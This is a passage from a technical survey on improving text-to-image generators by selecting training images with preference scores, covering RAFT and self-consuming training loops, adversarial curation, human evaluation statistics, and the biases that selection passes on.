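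The scoring program used an object detector to check the prompt's requirements, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works with a score for human preference. But during training, the generator also improved faster on PickScore, HPS v2.1, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, none of which was used to train it. With 16 prompts per round, or with 200 rounds, the advantage on GenEval was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

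### Real images instead of preference labels

The better image in a pair can still be bad, even if it wins by a large margin. For example, a hand with six fingers can easily beat one with nine. *OSPO* (2025) therefore discards a pair if the better image scores below 0.6 for matching its prompt. It also discards a pair if the worse image passes every question about the prompt, since that image may not be worse.

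In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) object more broadly to pairs of generated images. They show preferred images from Pick-a-Pic v2 that have visible faults or unnatural colours. A label on such a pair identifies the less bad image but doesn't give the generator an example of a good one. They instead use a real photograph as the better image. *RealDPO* (2025) applies the same idea to video generators, with real videos as the better examples.

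Chen and colleagues started with 25,096 professional photographs and kept the 10,475 with above-average colourfulness. A network found the most prominent part of each photograph, and an old version of Stable Diffusion redrew that part, usually making it worse. Each photograph and its altered copy formed a pair. They dropped pairs with almost no difference in PickScore. From the remaining 4,041, they kept the 512 whose photographs had the highest PickScores. Processing all the photographs would take about 52 GPU-hours and require no human labels.

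Training has two stages because photographs differ so much from what the generator makes. The first trains the generator to fit the photographs better than its own images, and the second applies DPO to the 512 pairs. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic test prompts. DeQA is an automatic measure of technical image quality. The last two rows show results from the same procedure with generated images in place of photographs. The images from Civitai, a site where people share generated images, had attracted many reactions from its users.

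| Training data | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs, ordinary DPO | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 pairs made from photographs | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Pairs made from Pick-a-Pic images | 21.26 | 7.85 | 3.68 |
| Pairs made from popular Civitai images | 21.57 | 8.67 | 4.01 |

The 512 pairs matched or beat the full set of labelled pairs on all three measures. In a test with 18 people and 60 prompts, participants also preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium after this training to both the original and a version trained with ordinary DPO. The improvement extended beyond photographic styles to anime, where the new version won on 11 of 15 prompts against the original and 9 of 15 against the DPO version, although 9 of 15 could easily be chance.

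These results show that a generator can improve without human labels on pairs, but they are weaker evidence that the better image in each pair should be real. Using popular generated images instead of photographs gave higher scores on every measure in the table. PickScore and HPSv3 may favour a generated look, but the Civitai version also scored slightly higher on DeQA, which measures technical quality. The first stage also contributed more than the pairs did, raising PickScore to 20.87 on its own, compared with 20.74 for the second stage alone.

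The method also depends on a preference model to choose the photographs. When they were not selected by colourfulness or PickScore, the generator's PickScore rose only to 20.88, lower than with ordinary DPO, although its HPSv3 and DeQA scores were still higher. Selecting by PickScore alone, and keeping the top 512 photographs, raised the generator's PickScore to 21.05.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with DPO trained on all the Pick-a-Pic pairs. FiFA had already outperformed that baseline using only 5,000 of the pairs. Both groups measured almost the same PickScore gain from training Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the full dataset (0.37 and 0.38), so their methods can be roughly compared. Training on FiFA's selected pairs raised PickScore by 0.82, while training on Chen and colleagues' photographs raised it by 0.39. FiFA had an advantage on this measure because it selected pairs by PickScore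 margin, so a test with human raters could still favour the photographs.

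## Repeating generation, selection and training

After fine-tuning a generator on selected images, a developer can use it to make new candidates, then select and train again. The best of the new images should score higher than the best of the previous set, so several rounds can raise scores more than one can. But the same preference model usually scores every round, so the effects of its errors also accumulate.

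### RAFT

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, describe this procedure for language models and image generators. The name stands for reward-ranked fine-tuning, and each round has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and have the current generator make $K$ images for each.
2. Score the images and keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the current generator on these images, then return to step 1 with the result.

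The rounds continue until the average score stops rising. Step 2 uses the earlier rule of keeping the best image for each prompt, with no minimum score.

Raising $K$, the number of candidates generated per prompt, brings diminishing gains, whereas a second round starts from a model whose outputs score higher on average. In Dong and colleagues' language-model experiments, the score levelled off after 15 to 18 rounds with $K=8$, and after 10 to 12 rounds with $K=16$ or $K=32$.

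An image experiment used RAFT to improve Stable Diffusion 1.5 at 256 × 256 pixels, a size it handles badly. The prompts were ten class names, such as "airplane" and "cat", and the score was LAION's aesthetic rating. The average rating rose from 4.63 to 6.14 in 8.4 minutes on one GPU, while the reinforcement learning method of Black and colleagues took 415 minutes to reach similar scores. This shows that the loop can quickly fix an obvious weakness, but the evidence consists of automatic scores and example images, with no human ratings. In a test described later, however, RAFT's results declined over three rounds.

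Dong and colleagues also offer an optional penalty that subtracts $\beta \log(p_{\text{current}}/p_{\text{original}})$ from each score before ranking. This lowers the rank of outputs that training has already made much more likely. They tested the penalty on language models. It is harder to apply to diffusion models, for the same reason that the original form of DPO is.

### What repeated selection converges to

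*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses the loop mathematically. Its example is Midjourney, which shows users four images and lets them enlarge one. The enlarged images end up in public datasets, and later generators may train on them, so the loop can also arise without anyone planning it.

Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the generator makes image $x$ after $t$ rounds. If selection happens within each prompt, the analysis applies to each prompt separately. The generator makes $K$ independent images, and someone chooses one with the softmax probabilities used earlier for choices among several images. The next generator then learns the distribution of the chosen images exactly:

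$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\, H(x), \qquad H(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K e^{s(x)}}{e^{s(x)} + \sum_{i=1}^{K-1} e^{s(x_i)}}\right].$$

The average is over the other $K-1$ candidates $x_i$, so $H(x)$ is $K$ times the chance that $x$ wins. An image can therefore become at most $K$ times as likely in one round. With many candidates, the denominator divided by $K$ approaches the average of $e^s$, and the formula becomes

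$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{s(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}]}.$$

Each round multiplies an image's probability by the exponential of its score and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After $t$ rounds the factor is $e^{t\,s(x)}$, the same as one round of exponential weighting at a temperature of $1/t$. Ten mild rounds therefore have the same effect as one round at a very low temperature, $1/10$.

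The central result is a lower bound on the improvement in each round, where $s_*$ is the highest possible score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{s}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{s}]}{e^{s_*}}.$$

To see why, let $a_i = e^{s_i}$ for each candidate in a group of $K$. The expected value of $a$ for the chosen candidate is $\sum a_i^2 / \sum a_i$. This exceeds the plain average by $\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2 / \sum a_i$, so the gain comes from differences between candidates. Because the average of $e^s$ can't exceed $e^{s_*}$, the gains and the variance must both tend to zero.

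The variance can rise in some rounds. For example, if the higher-scoring of two styles starts at 10% of the images, the variance rises until the styles are equally common, then falls. The theorem is about $e^s$ rather than the score $s$, but the average score can't fall either, because $H$ is larger for images with higher scores.

The proof assumes that scores have an upper limit, $s_*$, and that the original generator sometimes makes images that score close to it. It also assumes a fixed score, unlimited training images and a generator that learns their distribution perfectly. If the original generator has a positive probability of making images that score exactly $s_*$, the process converges to the original distribution restricted to those images. The only variety left is then among images with exactly the same top score, and a neural network rarely gives different images exactly the same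 score.

### Two styles

Suppose a generator draws the sleeping cat in a glossy style half the time and a matte style the other half, and glossy images score 0.5 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this means 62% of people prefer the glossy image to the matte one.

With many candidates, each round multiplies the odds of a glossy image by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$. After five rounds the odds are $e^{2.5} \approx 12$ to 1, and 92% of the images are glossy. After ten rounds the odds are about 148 to 1, and over 99% of the images are glossy, even though 38% of people prefer the other style.

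Fewer candidates slow this down. With four candidates, the glossy share is 87% after five rounds and 98% after ten; with two, it is 78% and 93%. RAFT can increase the share much faster because it always selects the highest-scoring image. If every glossy image scored above every matte one, RAFT with $K=8$ would keep a matte image only when all eight were matte, and 99.6% of the selected images would be glossy after one round. In practice, the scores of the two styles overlap, so the change is slower.

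Repeated rounds amplify an error in the preference model in the same way as a real preference. If people liked both styles equally but the model scored glossy images 0.2 too high, 73% of the images would be glossy after five rounds and 88% after ten.

### Adding real images every round

Now suppose that a fixed share $m$ of each round's training images are real ones, half glossy and half matte. If $g_t$ is the glossy share after $t$ rounds, then with many candidates

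$$g_{t+1} = \frac{m}{2} + (1-m)\,\frac{e^{0.5} g_t}{e^{0.5} g_t + 1 - g_t}.$$

| Real images in each round | Glossy after 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 61% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| 20% | 60% | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| 50% | 56% | 61% | 61% | 61% |

Even 10% real images keep the matte style at 12%. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give the limit for any number of styles, if the preferences stay fixed and there are many candidates:

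$$p_\infty(x) = m\, p_{\text{real}}(x)\,\frac{Z}{Z - (1-m)\,e^{s(x)}},$$

where $Z$ is the average of $e^s$ in the limit. High-scoring images become more common than in the real data, but every image that occurs there keeps at least $m$ times its original probability.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two guarantees for this mixture, assuming that the loop starts from the real distribution. The average of $e^s$ stays above its value for the real images by at least

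$$m^2(1-m)\,\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{real}}[e^s]}{e^{s_*}}.$$

The generator also stays within a fixed KL divergence of the real data if $m > 1 - 1/K$. With four candidates, this requires more than 75% real images. At 80%, no image becomes more than four times as likely as it is among the real ones. The condition is not necessary, because the shares in the two-style example still settle even though $K$ is unlimited and the theorem gives no bound. The reference images can also be unselected output from the original generator, which is easy to produce but reintroduces that generator's faults.

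The same threshold appears in Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, which extends the theory to raters with different tastes. Above the threshold, the loop has a single end point, and small changes in the scores move it only slightly. Without real images, a tiny change can alter the end point completely. If two styles tie and an error raises one style's score by 0.01, that style eventually takes over, but its share after ten rounds is still only 52.5%. Such small errors therefore matter less to a developer who stops after a few rounds than the theory's long-run results suggest.

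### Experiments on small images

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. In each round, their generator made 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500 according to scores from an image classifier. When the score was five times the predicted probability of an airplane, airplanes dominated the generated images within ten rounds. They then scored images by the classifier's confidence in its best guess. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the classes' shares of the images became unequal, even though this score was not meant to favour any class.

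With two thirds real images, the shares stayed roughly equal, while the average score rose and then levelled off. If each choice was among separate images, $K$ was 20 and the theorem's guarantee would have required over 95% real images, so the mixture was stable well outside the range the theorem covers.

In the runs without real images, FID became much worse. But precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, improved, so someone looking at the images one at a time would have seen no decline. Ferbach and colleagues attribute most of the change in FID to the unequal class shares.

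In Wei and colleagues' version, people's preferences also move towards whatever the generator shows them. When the initial preference was for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when it was for cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real images, the shares stayed close to equal in both runs.

Selecting with several scores is another way to keep variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) pick a score at random for each choice. They prove that two groups of images can both persist without real data if each score strongly favours its own group and images outside both groups become less likely every round. On CIFAR-10, where each score favoured one class, the final variety was equivalent to 1.0 equally common classes with one score, 3.0 with two and 5.4 with five. FID improved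 from 100.0 with one score to 77.6 with two and 35.9 with five.

Alternating between scores preserves variety only if they are used almost equally. When one score was used for 70% of the selections, variety fell to the equivalent of 1.04 classes. In the two-style example, if one score adds 0.5 to glossy images and another adds 0.5 to matte ones, equal use keeps both styles at 50%. Using the first score 60% of the time leads to 91% glossy images, and using it 70% of the time leads to only glossy images. Alternating also can't protect a style that all the scores rate too low, which may happen when preference models are trained on similar ratings.

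These experiments used classifiers instead of human ratings and had no text prompts. They show that the mechanism works in real networks, but they don't show how fast a text-to-image generator would lose variety. The theory also mostly treats one generator in isolation. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models train on each other's output, more human selection for one of them can worsen its long-run match with preferences. An image generator and a captioning model that supply each other's training data could form such a pair.

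### Choices made in bad faith

People who choose images on a public site may want to damage the generator. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, suppose that a share $\varphi$ of the choices follow a hostile score $\tilde s$. With many candidates, their update rule gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{s}] = \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}] + (1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{s}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{s}]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}[e^{s}, e^{\tilde s}]}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{\tilde s}]}.$$

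If the hostile score tends to be high where the real score is high, their covariance is positive and the generator still improves. If the covariance is negative enough, the average real score falls.

In the CIFAR-10 test, users preferred airplanes most and trucks least. An attacker altered the labels on 20% of the preference pairs, and the damage depended heavily on which labels were altered. When an algorithm chose the most damaging ones, the generator came to make mainly images of the three least popular classes. When the attacker chose labels at random, the generator still made a fair number of images of the two most popular classes, though the outcome varied between runs.

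Image quality did not visibly decline in either case, so checks for visual faults would not have revealed the attack. Mixing in real images moved the class shares towards those of the real data, but not towards what users wanted. Removing unusual votes is also risky, because it can remove the honest preferences of a minority.

### Signs of trouble and ways to limit it

Images for the same prompt can become more alike while the whole collection still looks diverse, because different prompts produce different subjects. Dong and colleagues' diversity measures stayed stable in their language-model experiments, but those measures compared responses to thousands of different prompts. To check for variety within each prompt, a developer can set aside about 50 prompts, make 16 images for each after every round, and measure the average distance between the image vectors for the same prompt. If this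 distance falls steadily from the original generator's value, that is a warning of lost variety, even if every image looks good.

The spread of scores within each group of candidates is also worth recording, because the gain from a round depends on it. When the spread is small, another round will improve the generator little. A small spread can mean that the generator has become reliably good or that it makes almost the same image every time, and the distances between images help distinguish these cases.

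The loop raises the preference model's scores even when they are wrong, so rising scores alone are not evidence of improvement. After each round, people should compare the new generator's images with those from the previous generator and the original. If the score keeps rising but people no longer prefer the new images, the generator is probably learning the preference model's errors. Dong and colleagues also recommend monitoring the selected images, where a repeated pose or an oversaturated palette may be visible before training spreads it further.

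Several choices slow the loss of variety or keep errors from building up:

- Run fewer rounds. In the two-style example, the glossy share is 82% after three rounds and over 99% after ten. Keep the generator from every round, so that it is possible to go back.
- Use fresh prompts in each round, as RAFT does. Repeating a small set encourages the generator to memorise one successful image for each prompt.
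- Add real images, especially of whatever selection is removing. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four CIFAR-10 classes to keep at least 8% of the output. A training mix with 50% real images, spread equally over all classes, failed for all four. A mix with 33%, chosen to favour those classes, succeeded.
- Penalise distance from the original generator. Fan and colleagues' penalty, which restored variety in the weighting experiments, was designed for repeated training on a generator's own images.
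- Retrain the preference model on ratings of the current generator's images, which may contain faults that its first raters never saw. If people's tastes shift towards what they see, new ratings will shift too, so some should come from people who haven't been looking at this generator's output.

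## Testing whether selection improved the generator

A generator fine-tuned on selected images has also trained for longer than the original, often on new captions and on web images mixed in for regularisation, and any of these differences can change its output. A side-by-side test can show that people prefer the new generator, but it takes further training runs to find out whether selecting images by score caused that preference.

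### Which generators to compare

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a generator on 10,000 high-scoring images and 20,000 regularisation images. To find out what the scores contributed, the developer needs two more runs of the same length. One replaces the 10,000 images with random ones for the same prompts, and the other uses only the regularisation images. Three side-by-side tests then separate the causes:

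- The selected version against the random version measures the effect of choosing by score.
- The random version against the regularisation-only version measures the effect of training on generated images at all.
- The regularisation-only version against the original measures the effect of further training on web images.

If the selection rule also drops prompts, as the cut-off for Muse did, a second random set drawn from all the prompts shows whether the changed mix of prompts matters. Few experiments have all these controls. The Muse experiment had none of them. The HPS experiment had one, a regularisation-only run, but people did not vote on its images.

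The best test directly compares the generator trained on selected data with the one trained on randomly chosen data. If each is instead compared with the original generator on 500 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and the difference between the win rates has a margin of about 6.2 points if the errors are independent.

Using the same training settings for every dataset is not always fair, because one dataset may need a lower learning rate or fewer steps than another. Startsev and colleagues, who made the 3,350-image *Alchemist* dataset, searched over learning rates and training lengths for every combination of generator and dataset. They chose the settings using 128 prompts and ran the final test on 500 others. They also varied the guidance scale and the number of generation steps, since a fine-tuned generator can look better merely because the default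 settings suit it. The best ImageReward score after fine-tuning was still higher than the best score before it.

### How many prompts are enough

With 100 prompts and one vote on each, a new generator that is only as good as the old one will usually win between 40 and 60 votes. A new generator needs at least 61 wins to pass a two-sided binomial test at the 5% level, meaning that two equally good generators would differ this much less than 5% of the time. A result of 55 wins is compatible with a true win rate of about 45% to 65%.

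Small tests also miss real improvements. The table shows how often a test with 100 prompts would detect a given advantage, and how many prompts a test would need to detect it 80% of the time.

| True win rate | Chance of detecting it with 100 prompts | Prompts needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 13% | 780 |
| 60% | 46% | 190 |
| 65% | 83% | 85 |
| 70% | 98% | 50 |

Asking more people about the same images helps less than adding prompts. Let $n$ be the number of prompts, $m$ the number of people who judge each one, and $\tau^2$ the variance between prompts in the share of people who prefer the new generator's image. For a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is

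$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{0.25-\tau^2}{m}\right)}.$$

Two people then agree with probability $0.5 + 2\tau^2$, so the 65% agreement common in these datasets implies $\tau^2 = 0.075$. With 300 votes, the margin of error is 7.2 points if three people judge each of 100 prompts, and 5.7 points if one person judges each of 300 prompts. Even an unlimited number of people could not reduce the margin on 100 prompts below 5.4 points.

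The choice of prompts can also change the result. Dai and colleagues tested Emu on 1,600 PartiPrompts, a public test set, and on 2,100 prompts based on what people ask image generators for. The fine-tuned version won 82.9% of comparisons for visual appeal on PartiPrompts and 91.2% on the other set.

None of these margins accounts for chance differences between training runs. Two runs on the same data can produce different generators, and so can two randomly chosen control sets. In testing SPROUT, Hu and colleagues repeated each method three times and gave random prompt selection the same number of prompts and images per round. They also tested on benchmarks not used in training. SPROUT reached random selection's best score in 2.30 times fewer rounds on DPG-Bench and 2.65 times fewer on T2I-CompBench++, close to the 2.27 on GenEval. A lead that holds across benchmarks and throughout training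 is better evidence that selection helped than a single lead at the final step.

### Questions about more than one quality

Dai and colleagues had five people compare the visual appeal of each pair of images without seeing the prompt. Three people compared faithfulness to the prompt, which they could see, and were told to ignore appeal. On PartiPrompts, the fine-tuned version won 36.7% of the faithfulness comparisons, lost 21.0% and tied the rest. Leaving out the ties would give a win rate of 64%, so readers need to know how a paper treats ties to interpret its win rate. Dai and colleagues suspect that faithfulness improved because people had written the captions for the fine-tuning images by hand. If so, the improvement came from the captions rather than the selection.

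Startsev and colleagues had three trained annotators compare each pair of images on fit to the prompt, attractiveness, richness of detail and freedom from defects, and took the majority judgment on each. After fine-tuning on *Alchemist*, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large won 62% of comparisons with the original for attractiveness and 72% for detail, but only 41% for freedom from defects. A test of attractiveness alone would have missed the worse result on defects. Startsev and colleagues suspect that more detailed scenes give the generator more opportunities to make mistakes.

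Automatic benchmarks can be just as narrow. The heuristic filter in the *MOSS-Image Technical Report* ruined text rendering but hardly changed the DPG-Bench score. It also lowered the GenEval score from 0.648 to 0.624 and the score on the OneIG benchmark from 0.436 to 0.348. The filtered version's images measured farther from real images than the unfiltered version's at all 32 checkpoints the developers tested, so an unlucky final checkpoint cannot explain the decline.

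### A judge that did not choose the images

A preference model will tend to overrate a generator trained on images it selected. Xu and colleagues give an example of this bias from a test without fine-tuning, in which three preference models each picked the best of 64 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4. ImageReward gave its own picks an average score of 1.34, compared with 0.70 for PickScore's picks and 0.11 for ordinary images. People preferred both models' picks to ordinary images at nearly the same rate, 73% of the time for ImageReward's and 72% for PickScore's.

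Evaluating the generator with preference models that did not select its training images makes the test less circular. Sun and colleagues selected images with HPS v2.1, PickScore and LAION's aesthetic predictor, then also evaluated the generator with ImageReward and MPS. But these two models learned from similar human choices and may miss the same flaws.

Automatic scores can also differ from human judgments. SDXL's average ImageReward score was lower after training on *Alchemist* (0.76) than after training on an equally large LAION set (0.81). In the side-by-side test, however, annotators judged the *Alchemist* version's images more attractive, more detailed and freer of defects, and saw almost no difference in how well the images fitted their prompts. A developer can use automatic scores to discard weak versions during training, but needs human annotators for the final comparison.

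### Filtering, weighting, RAFT and ReFL compared

Xu and colleagues compared four ways of using the preference model ImageReward to improve the generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained each version for one pass through its data, with the same learning rate and batch size. People then ranked the images for 466 real user prompts from DiffusionDB and 90 prompts designed to be difficult. The table shows how often each version won against the original.

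| Method | Real user prompts | Designed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, with rejected images labelled "Weird image." | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Linear weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, one round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, two rounds | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, three rounds | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| ReFL (gradients from the score) | 58.8% | 58.5% |

Xu and colleagues offer a reason for each result. They think RAFT overfits as the rounds continue, and that even its best candidate may be poor when a user's prompt is hard. Weighting images between 0 and 1 reduces the influence of bad ones but does not remove it. Filtering handles bad images better because it labels them, but it is still less direct than ReFL. They add that the original tests of RAFT and weighting did not use real users' prompts, which are more varied and complex.

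The experiment is valuable because people judged all the methods together, but the ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. If people ranked the images for each user prompt once, the total number of wins implies that about a fifth of the comparisons were ties. That would leave around 370 votes for each pair of methods and a margin of error of about five points, so filtering's lead over the original is barely distinguishable from chance. ReFL won only 52% of the time against filtering, which doesn't show that either is better. RAFT's decline over three rounds, however, is far too large to be chance.

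The training sets also differed more than the shared total of 20,000 images suggests:

- **Filtering** used 10,000 preferred and 10,000 rejected images from DiffusionDB, plus 20,000 web images.
- **Weighting** used ten generated images for each of only 2,000 prompts, plus 20,000 web images.
- **RAFT** generated 100,000 images in each round and trained on the best 10,000, apparently without web images to keep it from drifting.

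The weights also favored better images only very slightly. Xu and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the lowest in the set became 0 and the highest 1. ImageReward scores are roughly normal, and the extremes of 20,000 scores lie about four standard deviations from the mean. An average image would therefore get a weight of 0.5, and an image one standard deviation better would get 0.625. Such weights raise the average score of the training data by only 0.25 standard deviations, compared with up to 1.54 for keeping the best of ten. The weighted run was close to training on the generator's unsorted output, so its poor result is little evidence of how steeper weights, such as exponential ones, would perform.

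RAFT's first round, which resembles the Muse procedure without the minimum score, produced no improvement. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they used different generators, preference models and questions. But the Muse result may not carry over to general preference on difficult prompts.

The result also calls for caution because Xu and colleagues both proposed the winning method and set up its competitors, and because the generator dates from 2022. Newer generators make fewer obvious mistakes and have often already been fine-tuned. The experiment also did not include a version trained on random images, or one trained only on the web images, which had already been selected using LAION's aesthetic score.

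In the separate test described above, the generator fine-tuned using ReFL with ImageReward won 58% of comparisons with the original generator. Using the preference model to pick the best of 64 images from the original generator won 73%. Fine-tuning therefore achieved only part of the improvement available from selecting among the original generator's images.

### Choosing images by hand

Hand-picking is the most direct alternative to a learned score, though Emu's images first passed through automatic filters that included an aesthetic score. Dai and colleagues measured how the number of hand-picked images affects the result by comparing versions of their generator with SDXL. The generator won 24.8% of comparisons for visual appeal without fine-tuning, 60.3% after fine-tuning on a random 100 of the images, 63.2% with 1,000, and 67.0% with all 2,000.

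Most of the gain came from the first 100 images, which suggests that people could pick a useful set in a few days without a preference model.

However, the experiment doesn't show that people choose better training images than a predicted score does. Dai and colleagues don't report training on the 2,000 images with the highest predicted scores, or on 2,000 chosen at random from the 200,000 that the annotators started with. They also warn that other prompts, annotators or guidelines could give different results.

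### Choosing by signals inside a generator

Startsev and colleagues used the internal activity of a trained diffusion model as a measure of image quality. They started with about 10 billion web images and used safety checks, quality classifiers and the removal of near-duplicates to reduce them to 300 million. The final selection then worked as follows:

1. People sorted 1,000 images into a better and a worse group, looking for attractive, detailed images with good colour.
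2. The diffusion model processed each image with slight noise added, along with a fixed prompt containing words such as "aesthetic", "complex" and "blurry".
3. For every word and every cross-attention layer, where the network relates words to parts of the image, the method measured how strongly the layer responded to the word.
4. It found the combinations of word and layer that best separated the two groups, and added up their responses to give each image a score.
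5. The 3,350 highest-scoring images became the dataset, with new captions in the style of user prompts.

This score still depends on human judgement, but on only 1,000 sorted images. The table shows how often the model trained on *Alchemist* beat three alternatives. Each range covers five versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Alternative | Fit to prompt | Attractiveness | Detail | Freedom from defects |
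|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 49–57% | 57–69% | 67–81% | 41–56% |
| 3,350 LAION images with an aesthetic score of at least 6.5 | 47–49% | 56–60% | 72–78% | 45–57% |
| Equally many images chosen by quality classifiers | 78–94% | 46–63% | 46–59% | 62–79% |

The comparison with LAION controls for the number of images but not their source. If the LAION images kept their web captions, the captions could also explain part of the difference. Training on all 31,000 suitable LAION images did not eliminate the difference.

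The last comparison is a better test of the selection rule, because both sets come from the same pool and went through the same other steps. The classifiers learned from human ratings of quality, aesthetics and complexity. Training on the images they chose gave results about as attractive as training on the other set, but the results followed prompts much less closely and had more defects. Startsev and colleagues attribute this to overly complex images and to strict thresholds that narrowed the range of subjects. A strict rule can damage qualities that its scores don't measure. These classifiers judge images without prompts, though, so the result may not apply to preference models such as ImageReward. Startsev and colleagues don't report training a version on a random sample of the 300 million images.

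### Fine-T2I and changing tastes

Ma and colleagues, who built Fine-T2I, do not treat any aesthetic score as ground truth, because tastes change and even a combination of several scores can contradict what people like. They relied instead on the quality of recent generators and the judgement of professional photographers, and used their aesthetic predictor only as a practical aid.

Their evaluation follows the same principle, relying mainly on human comparisons for 500 prompts, with GenEval as a supplement. GenEval scores rose from 0.32 to 0.41 for LlamaGen and from 0.55 to 0.61 for SDXL. To compare datasets, volunteers chose the best of three images, each from a version of LlamaGen trained on a different set, so the win rate expected by chance is 33%. The sets ranged from about 60,000 images to 6 million, so this comparison tests whole datasets rather than ways of choosing from one pool.

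### Comparisons at equal size

Ding and colleagues provide the widest comparison of selection rules at one dataset size, 15 million LAION images. The aesthetic score beat random selection on FID, but not every score did. Random selection gave an FID of 19.70. Selecting by clarity improved it to 17.85 and by frequency content to 18.77, but selecting by edge density worsened it to 20.13. All three of these rules lowered GenEval, from 0.263 with random selection to 0.225 for clarity, 0.252 for frequency content and 0.243 for edge density. Selecting by each image's effect on a small generator's training gave the best FID, 16.20, and a GenEval score of 0.265, almost the same as random selection.

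This advantage was smaller under conditions closer to ordinary fine-tuning. With 6 million images, their method improved FID over random selection by 2.47 when they trained a small generator from scratch, but by only 0.43 when they fine-tuned FLUX-mini, a larger generator that was already trained and so had less to learn from the selected images. The method also helped less on a clean set of images made by FLUX than on a mixed set of good and bad images, because the clean set had less to remove. All these results come from automatic measures, without human votes.

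Sun and colleagues tested the ranking within a set of 2,312 images that had already passed their first filter. The table gives average scores for SDXL after training on each part of the set.

| Training images | Steps | HPS v2.1 | Aesthetic score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,312 | 1,000 | 32.20 | 6.08 | 0.987 |
| Lowest-scoring 500 | 500 | 31.86 | 5.94 | 1.040 |
| Random 500 | 500 | 33.10 | 6.07 | 1.110 |
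| Top 100 | 200 | 33.23 | 6.13 | 1.138 |

The top 100 did best, but the random 500 came very close and beat the full set on two of the three scores. Without a random 100 or a top 500, one can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of fewer images and fewer steps. The lowest-scoring 500 can be compared with the random 500 at equal size, and they did worse on every measure. Still, the original SDXL averaged between 27.3 and 28.0 on HPS v2.1 across Sun and colleagues' test sets, so the lowest-scoring 500 seem to have produced about three quarters of the top 100's gain. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the final ranking, such as the first filter, the weighting of the loss, or the rewritten prompts used to make the images.

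Training on preference pairs selected by FiFA also worked better than training on random sets of the same size. In *LACON* (2026), a generator trained on moderately filtered data did better than one trained on all the data. The generator trained on all the data sometimes drew watermarks or blank borders. But a heavily filtered set did worse and left gaps in what the generator could draw. These experiments support removing the worst images more consistently than keeping only the best.

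### A checklist for reading a claimed improvement

- **Baseline.** Look for a version trained on equally many random images from the same pool. If the only comparison is with the original generator, the result supports the whole procedure, not the scores.
- **Other changes.** Check whether the selected and control sets had the same kind of captions, regularisation images and number of training steps, and whether each had its own search for good settings.
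- **Prompts.** Count the prompts rather than the votes, and check that none appeared in training or helped to choose the final version. Treat a win rate under 61% on 100 prompts, or under 55% on 500, as inconclusive.
- **Ties.** Find the shares of wins, losses and ties. In a choice among three or more images, work out the win rate expected by chance.
- **Questions.** See whether people judged faults, fit to the prompt and appeal separately. If they judged only the quality used for selection, the others may have become worse.
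- **Judge.** Disregard a gain measured only by the preference model that chose the images. Give some weight to other preference models and more to blind human votes.
- **Repetition.** Look for several training runs, or at least for a lead that persists across checkpoints and benchmarks.
- **Competing methods.** Check who set up the methods that lost, and whether their data and weights were reasonable versions of the originals.
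- **Starting point.** Ask how good the generator was before fine-tuning. A large gain on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak evidence about a current generator.

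## Biases that selection passes on to the generator

A blind side-by-side test can miss a bias that the voters share with the preference model. If people tend to choose the image with the more attractive face, a model trained on their choices will give such images higher scores. Selection then makes attractive faces more common in the training data, and voters will probably like the images the generator produces. To detect this, a developer has to check what the images show as well as which ones people prefer.

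### From the score to the generator

Suppose some of the candidate images have a particular feature, such as bright light. Filtering changes their share of the data by a simple ratio:

$$\text{share after} = \text{share before} \times \frac{\text{fraction of images with the feature that pass}}{\text{fraction of all images that pass}}.$$

The formula is the same whether brightly lit images are better or the preference model overrates them. The earlier best-of-eight calculation applies to features that vary by degree. If such a feature has a correlation of $r$ with the score among images for one prompt, keeping the highest-scoring of eight raises the feature's average by $1.42r$ standard deviations. A correlation of 0.3 shifts the average by 0.43 standard deviations in one round, and further rounds add to the shift.

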